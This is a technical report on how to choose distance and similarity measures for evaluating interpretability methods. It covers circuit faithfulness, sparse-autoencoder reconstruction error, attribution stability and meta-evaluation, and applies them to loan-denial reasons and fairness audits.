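The measure is therefore a weighted logit difference over the whole vocabulary. When each model is nearly certain of its next token, the measure nearly equals the ordinary logit difference between those two tokens. Cheng and colleagues note that plain KL could give a high score to a connection that moves the output away from both distributions.

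The other study, *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), copied weights as well as activations from a model trained to follow instructions into its base model. It used both KL and a projection onto an internal direction associated with following instructions to locate the later components that turn an instruction into a response, and it reports qualitatively similar patterns. This is better evidence of robustness because KL measures the output and the projection measures an internal state, but the two scores could still rank individual components differently.

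### How faithful is a circuit?

Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the same circuit and metric but changed how they replaced the rest of the network. They varied whether they replaced whole components or single connections, whether they used average activations or activations from another prompt, and whether they did this at every token or only where the circuit's description allowed. Some combinations gave more than 100% and others less than 0%. Replacing single connections at specific tokens, which best matches the published description of the circuit, gave a median well above 100%.

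The faithfulness score also depends on the order of averaging. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%, while averaging the two prompts' percentages gives 138%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues found substantially higher values when they averaged the percentages instead. A few individual prompts had values of tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's logit difference is close to zero. A circuit can therefore have a good average score and still fail on many prompts.

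Studies also differ in what they count as zero faithfulness. Miller and colleagues divide the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, while Hanna and colleagues first subtract the model's value on corrupted prompts from both. On a test of gender bias, GPT-2 small has a logit difference of 0.88 on clean prompts and −3.22 on corrupted ones. A circuit with a logit difference of −1 would score −114% with the simple ratio and 54% with the subtraction.

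The meaning of an accuracy score also depends on which activations are used as replacements. On a task with three possible sports, Miller and colleagues found an accuracy of about 33% when they replaced the whole model's activations with averages. When they used activations from a prompt about another sport, accuracy was 0%, because those activations pointed to a wrong answer. An accuracy of 20% would therefore be below the reference level in the first test and above it in the second.

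Which circuit is correct can depend on what replaces the removed activations. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny model built to run a known program, in which one connection carries only the positions of the tokens. The circuit needs this connection if its activations are replaced with zeros, which erase the positions, but not if they are replaced with activations from another prompt, where the positions are the same. Once the reference circuit assumed the same replacement as the search, all three search methods that Conmy and colleagues had compared recovered it perfectly on this model and a second one.

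A circuit that recovers 130% of the model's logit difference performs the task more strongly than one that recovers 95%, but it matches the model less closely. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, therefore has one score for performance and another for distance from 100%. The distance score is the appropriate one when the circuit is meant to explain the model.

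### Overlap with a known circuit

Another way to judge a circuit is to compare it with a trusted one. Hanna and colleagues compared two fast, gradient-based estimates of activation patching, EAP and EAP-IG, on GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections. EAP uses the gradient at the clean input, and EAP-IG averages gradients along the path from the corrupted input to the clean one.

| Agreement with activation patching | Closer method |
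|---|---|
| Kendall's tau over all connections | EAP |
| Pearson correlation | EAP-IG |
| Overlap among the top 50 or fewer | EAP-IG |

The reversal occurs because the tail again dominates Kendall's tau. If a circuit contains 300 connections, fewer than 2% of all pairs of connections include any of them. The faithfulness results here support Pearson and top-n overlap. Across six tasks, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, and on subject-verb agreement EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 connections.

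Overlap can still mislead when one missing connection is essential. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-found IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. The equivalent circuit for the greater-than task had a faithfulness of 51%. Overlap counts every component equally, but the model may fail without a particular one, such as the connection from the input to the first MLP.

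The Jaccard index is also symmetric, so it can't show when one circuit works better on another's task than the reverse. The circuits for naming a word's category and for matching capitals to countries have a Jaccard index of 0.58. The category circuit reaches a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reaches only 0.2 on the category task. Hanna and colleagues suggest weighting each connection by its importance, which would make the comparison more like the head-weighted measures for attributions.

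### Reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope these features are easier to interpret than single neurons. Training usually minimizes the squared L2 distance between the original activation and its reconstruction, plus a penalty for using many features. But L2 weights errors in every direction equally, even though errors in some directions affect the rest of the network more than others.

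For a small reconstruction error e, the change in the logits is approximately Je, where J is the matrix of the logits' derivatives with respect to the activation. The effect on the output is then

KL ≈ ½ Var(Je),

where the variance is over the vocabulary, weighted by the original probabilities. An error that shifts all logits equally has no effect, while an error of the same length that separates two likely tokens can have a large one.

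For example, suppose an activation has a length of 10, its reconstruction error has a length of 0.2, and the model assigns two possible next tokens a probability of 0.5 each. The error's squared length is only 0.04% of the activation's. If the error lies in a direction that changes the logit difference between the tokens by 10 per unit, the shift is 2 and KL is 0.43. With the same L2 error in a direction that changes the logit difference by 0.1 per unit, the shift is 0.02 and KL is 0.00005.

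In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Gurnee (2024) replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructions or random points at the same L2 distance from the original activations. The reconstructions raised KL divergence about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. By this comparison, the SAEs' errors were unusually harmful for their size.

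Later work questioned the reference level. A random direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions mostly points where real activations hardly vary, so the model may be unusually insensitive to it. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) used random directions that better reflect how real activations vary. With these directions as the reference, the KL from reconstruction errors was no longer unusually high. This result removes the evidence that the errors are abnormal, but KL is still worth measuring because an ordinary error can change the model's output.

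In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders to minimise the KL divergence between the outputs of the original and altered models. These autoencoders preserved more of the model's performance with fewer active features. Later layers can compute the answer differently even when the output KL is low, so the researchers also tested a version that penalises L2 errors in those layers.

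## How to choose a measure

No measure suits every comparison. A good one is sensitive to the differences that matter for the explanation's purpose and insensitive to the rest. Published work supports most of the steps below individually, but the combined procedure is this report's own.

| Step | Reason | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the decision that the explanation serves and the differences that would alter it | A change can be serious for one reader and irrelevant to another | Literature |
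| 2. List the changes that should cost nothing | They would otherwise add to the distance | Literature on single measures, combined |
| 3. Choose the weight on head and tail, and test the measure on planted changes | A measure's name does not reveal its weighting | Planted changes from the literature, their use for choosing a weighting a synthesis |
| 4. Set reference levels from reruns, retrained models and chance | Raw scores have no common scale | Literature |
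| 5. Report a second measure with the opposite weighting, and claim a direction only if both show it | A finding may hold only for the head or the tail | Synthesis |
| 6. Score attacks with a measure that did not steer them | A search exploits the quirks of its own measure | Literature |

### The decision and the differences that would alter it

A list of important features can mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that faithfulness tests conflict because explanations leave unclear which such claim is meant. They advise testers to ask which claim fits the explanation's use instead of looking for one correct test. They rewrite eight published tests in a common form and find three differences: which altered inputs are compared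 with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how the results are combined.

Bylinskii and colleagues match measures to purposes for maps that predict where people look in photographs. These are some of their recommendations:

| Purpose | Measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding every target, as in surveillance | KL or AUC | KL penalises misses heavily |
| Finding targets when the rough location is enough | Wasserstein | Small shifts cost little |
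| Judging how much more important one region is than another, as in image compression | Histogram intersection (1 − TVD) | It uses the sizes of the values |
| General benchmark of maps that need not be probabilities | Pearson | It treats misses and false alarms alike |

AUC is the probability that a point people looked at has a higher value on the map than another point. It uses only the order of the values, so Bylinskii and colleagues advise against it for compression. Their recommendations apply to attributions only by analogy, although *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023) uses measures from saliency research to compare attribution maps.

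### Changes that should cost nothing

Making a measure ignore one kind of change usually hides something else as well:

| Change that should cost nothing | Suitable choice | What it can also hide |
|---|---|---|
| All values double | Cosine, Pearson or a rank measure | A larger total effect on the output |
| Tied features appear in a different order | Tau-b, or RBO with shared ranks | Small real differences that the software has set to zero |
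| A map shifts by one pixel | Wasserstein, or overlap within a small window | A thin highlight that moves off an object |
| A synonym replaces a word | Overlap after matching the two words | A change in how the model uses the word |

Some disagreement between measures comes from the format of the inputs. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) converted several models' eye-movement maps into probability distributions and derived new maps from those. The models' rankings under different measures then agreed much more closely, though not completely.

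### Planted changes

A tester can check how a measure weights changes by testing it on ones whose importance is already clear. Suppose a lender gives refused applicants three reasons in no particular order. The table shows three changes to the example list of seven features, in which A, B and C rank highest. Only swapping C and D changes the reasons the applicant receives.

| Measure | C and D swap | A and B swap | D to G reverse |
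|---|---|---|---|
| Desired result | Change | No change | No change |
| Top-3 overlap (similarity) | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| RBO, p = 0.5 (similarity) | 0.958 | 0.500 | 0.969 |
| Kendall's tau (similarity) | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.429 |
| L2 (distance) | 0.028 | 0.141 | 0.089 |

Only top-3 overlap gives the desired result. RBO at p = 0.5 puts most of its weight on the top of the ranking, but it responds mainly to the order of the first two reasons, and that order does not matter here.

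When Bylinskii and colleagues set above-average pixels in true eye-movement maps to zero, they also put the damage on a common scale for all measures:

(best score − observed score) / (best score − chance score).

The best score is an estimate of how well an unlimited number of people would predict other people's eye movements. For AUC, this score is 0.92, and a map with the same value everywhere scores 0.50. A map with 75% of these pixels removed scores 0.67, so the damage is (0.92 − 0.67)/(0.92 − 0.50) = 60%. A value above 100% means the damaged map scores worse than the uniform one.

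| Measure | 25% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 2% | 17% |
| Pearson | 15% | 50% |
| AUC | 17% | 60% |
| Histogram intersection | 33% | 82% |
| KL | 122% | 391% |

Deliberately damaging explanations can also expose faulty faithfulness tests. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) damaged explanations by known amounts and checked whether six scores detected it. Infidelity, which compares the output changes an explanation predicts with the real ones, failed to detect that an explanation had been permuted. The damaged explanation even scored better on complexity and sparseness, which measure only how concentrated the attributions are and not whether the right features have the large values. One of the six scores was Selbæk and Hammer's own, which measures how well the explanation can rebuild the model's predictions on new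 data.

Another common check is whether the attributions add up to the change in the model's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that methods designed to have this property pass trivially. They would still pass if someone shuffled the attributions among the features, because the total would stay the same.

When testers know which of two explanations is more faithful, they can count how often a metric ranks it higher. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) adopts this count, called diagnosticity, and extends it to natural-language explanations by editing the model.

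### Requirements for a stability measure

Feature selection is the choice of which inputs a model should use. Researchers test its stability by repeating the selection on resampled data, which produces a collection of feature sets much like the top-k sets from repeated explanations. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, set five requirements for a stability measure:

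1. It is defined for any collection of feature sets, including sets of different sizes.
2. It strictly decreases as the variance in the selection of each feature increases.
3. It has constant upper and lower bounds that do not depend on how many features exist or how many are selected.
4. It reaches its maximum if and only if all the sets are identical.
5. Its expected value is constant when the sets are random (correction for chance).

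None of the 15 published measures that they examined met all five. The Jaccard index fails only the correction for chance. They therefore proposed

Φ = 1 − (average of s² over all d features) / ((k/d)(1 − k/d)), where s² = (M/(M − 1)) × p(1 − p).

M is the number of runs, k the average number of selected features, and p the share of runs that select a given feature. Random sets have an expected Φ of 0, and identical sets have a Φ of 1.

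For example, suppose five runs on a model with ten features give the top-three sets ABC, ABD, ABC, ACD and ABE. The values of p for A to E are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so the values of s² are 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Their sum is 1, and the average over all ten features is 0.1. The denominator is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which gives Φ = 1 − 0.1/0.21 = 0.52.

The same five sets would be less impressive if the model had only five features:

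| Features in the model | Average overlap | Overlap expected by chance | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.66 |

Nogueira and colleagues also derive confidence intervals. For the model with ten features, the 95% interval runs from 0.37 to 0.67, but this is approximate because the formula assumes many runs. They borrow a scale from research on agreement between raters, on which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent. The interval extends below 0.40, so five runs are too few to rule out poor stability here.

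Φ does not use the order of the features within each set. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell, 2020) uses Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure the stability of rankings as well as sets.

### Reference levels

The right reference level depends on the claim:

| Question | Reference level |
|---|---|
| Did changing the input alter the explanation? | Reruns on the unchanged input |
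| Is this difference unusual for models trained in the same way? | Retrained models |
| Do two explanations agree at all? | Random lists or explanations of other inputs |

Reruns and retrained models are not interchangeable as references. Hwang and colleagues found that SHAP explanations generally varied more between retrained models than between reruns on small datasets, and less on large ones.

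Random lists are a weak reference if a model relies on the same few features for almost everyone, because explanations of unrelated people will then overlap far more than random lists do. Using explanations of other inputs as the reference accounts for this overlap. Bylinskii and colleagues do the equivalent for eye movements by using the map of another photograph as a control.

Agreement between reruns and agreement expected by chance can serve as reference levels that put scores on a common scale. If the top-three overlap is 0.80 between reruns, 0.30 by chance and 0.55 after an edit to the input, the edit has removed half of the agreement above chance, since (0.80 − 0.55)/(0.80 − 0.30) = 0.5. This calculation applies the formula of Bylinskii and colleagues, with the overlap between reruns as the best score.

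### A second measure

The second measure should differ from the main one in weighting, not just in type. Kendall's tau and KL would be a poor pair because the tail reversal is the larger change under both. Tau and RBO at p = 0.5 would be better.

If method A is more stable than method B on both measures, by more than the variation between reruns, the tester can say so without qualification. If the measures disagree, a narrower claim may still hold, such as "A's top three features change less often than B's", and that may be all that matters to a reader who sees only three features.

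An attack needs to be scored with a different measure from the one that guides its search, because the search may find changes that affect only the guiding measure. Burger, Chen and Le used different measures for searching and scoring in their 2023 attack on LIME. Near-identical measures, such as the Jaccard index and overlap for the same k, are too similar for this purpose. If the explanation method is random, the tester should also explain the final input again with fresh samples.

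### Tests of evaluation scores

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, introduced MetaQuantus, which tests evaluation scores without needing a correct explanation. It makes small changes to the input or the model's weights that preserve the predicted class, and large changes that alter it. It then measures four things, each from 0 to 1:

- whether the scores stay similar after a small change, measured by the average p-value of a statistical test
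- whether they differ after a large change, measured by 1 minus the average p-value
- how many explanation methods keep their rank after a small change
- how often the score gets worse after a large change.

The final result is the average of the four. The table gives the ImageNet results, averaged over changes to the input and to the model. The last two rows are calculated for comparison.

| Score | Similar after small change | Different after large change | Rank kept | Worse after large change | Average |
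|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Flipping | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Max-Sensitivity | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Complexity | 0.20 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Random numbers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same number every time | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Faithfulness Correlation removes random groups of pixels and correlates the change in output with the pixels' total attribution. On ImageNet, it scores close to random numbers on all four criteria. Pixel-Flipping, a version of the Deletion test, does clearly better. The average of the four criteria can mislead, however. Complexity has a better average than Faithfulness Correlation partly because it always ranks the explanation methods in the same order, yet it gets worse after only 17% of large changes.

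Hedström and colleagues caution that a reliable score may not measure what it is supposed to measure. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) later used MetaQuantus to test Pixel-Flipping and two other scores with and without a proposed modification.

Other tests use cases where the right answer is known. *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) examined Max-Sensitivity and Avg-Sensitivity, the largest and the average distance between an input's explanation and those of slightly altered inputs. Both correctly gave a distance of zero for exact explanations of a decision tree, but neither identified random noise as unstable. Neither distance has an upper limit, so a reference level is needed to decide what value means "completely unstable".

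### Three reasons for a refused loan

Lenders in the United States must give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure, proposed by researchers at Wells Fargo, that groups related columns into factors and reports the factors with the largest Shapley values.

Applicants use the reasons to correct errors or improve their record, so a difference matters if it changes which factors they see. Swapping two columns within one factor should not increase the distance, and neither should changes below the third factor. The measure should therefore be the overlap between the top three factors, corrected for chance. The right reference level is the overlap between reruns on the same model, because that model made the decision.

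The refused applicant whom Hwang and colleagues describe received two explanations with no top-three features in common. Two random sets of three from the dataset's 16 features would share 19% of their features on average, so these explanations agree less than would be expected by chance.

L2 is a useful second measure here. If the top-three set changes but L2 is tiny, the third and fourth factors are probably almost tied. The lender could then average more runs or list a fourth reason. It should not ignore the change, because under the official interpretation of the rule, a notice may not leave out a principal reason.

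The lender also has to choose whom to compare the applicant with. The Wells Fargo illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every predictor. Shanklin and colleagues prefer one near the approval threshold, which shows more directly where the application fell short. Stability tests cannot determine which profile is better, since explanations can be equally repeatable with either.

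### An audit for a protected attribute

An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses sex or age at all should examine the scores that the explanations assign to that feature across many applicants. Top-three overlap would never detect a feature that ranked twelfth for every applicant, and a distance over the whole list would mix its effect with changes in every other feature.

Suppose the attribute adds 0.003 to the score of half the applicants and subtracts 0.003 from the rest, and sampling noise in the explanation has a standard deviation of 0.004. The auditor explains the score of each of 1,000 applicants twice, with independent samples.

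| Summary | Attribute not used | Attribute used |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants with the attribute in the top three | 0 | 0 |
| Average value | 0 | 0 |
| Average absolute value | 0.0032 | 0.0040 |
| Average product of the two runs | 0 | 0.000009 |

The average value doesn't show the effect because the two groups cancel out. The average absolute value is above zero even without an effect, so it needs a reference level. Multiplying the values from the two runs and averaging the products solves both problems, since independent noise averages out and a real effect gives a positive product whatever its sign. The average product is about 12 standard errors above zero.

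This calculation would not remove systematic errors. The auditor can check for them by explaining a copy of the model that holds the attribute constant. The auditor can then add effects of known size to this copy to find the smallest effect the audit can detect. As a second measure, the auditor can change the attribute directly and record how far the model's log-odds move.

Neither check detects indirect discrimination through features that correlate with the attribute. Shanklin and colleagues note that a 2026 change to the US lending rule removed its test for discriminatory effects but kept the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic.

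### Objections

One explanation may have to serve conflicting purposes. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high credit utilisation raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together:

| Factor | Shapley value | Reduction if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
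| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help more. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone does not always work. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so both would seem unimportant. Separate measures can show how well a notice serves each purpose, but choosing between the purposes is a legal or ethical decision.

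Reference models depend on their own assumptions, as the Dirichlet and Mallows models did for SHAP. Reruns and retrained models don't require an assumed distribution, but they capture only the randomness that the tester varies. Hwang and colleagues could not fully control the random seed inside Kernel SHAP. Repetition is also slow, and one of their configurations with 9,000 test cases took about 24 hours per run. Repeating the explanation for a random sample of cases would take less time. Even a difference well above the reference level may not matter in practice, which is why the procedure starts with the decision.

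Choosing the measure that best matches human judgement tends to favour plausible explanations. Gevaert and colleagues warn that an explanation can make sense to people without being true to the model. People also give more weight to the largest values. Bylinskii and colleagues describe a study where people compared eye-movement maps and relied mainly on the brightest areas. Their ranking was closest to those from Pearson and histogram intersection, and furthest from those from KL and Wasserstein. A measure chosen this way would be a poor fit for the audit. People are better placed to judge whether two explanations would lead them to different decisions, which the survey on LENS did not cover.

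Reporting several measures also makes it easier to pick a favourable result. Dembinsky and colleagues found more than 400 evaluation metrics, counting variants. Nogueira and colleagues repeat a warning that having many stability measures can lead to publication bias, because researchers may favour the one that makes their method look most stable. If two methods are equally good and a researcher tries nine independent measures, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of finding at least one false difference is 37%. If the measures are correlated, the chance is lower but still above 5%.

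Researchers should choose the main measure, second measure, cutoff, data preparation and reference levels before seeing the results. They can do this by testing planted changes on invented lists or on data that they exclude from the final comparison. If the chosen measure later proves unusable, for example because KL divergence is infinite, they should report the original result alongside the replacement and label the replacement as chosen afterwards.
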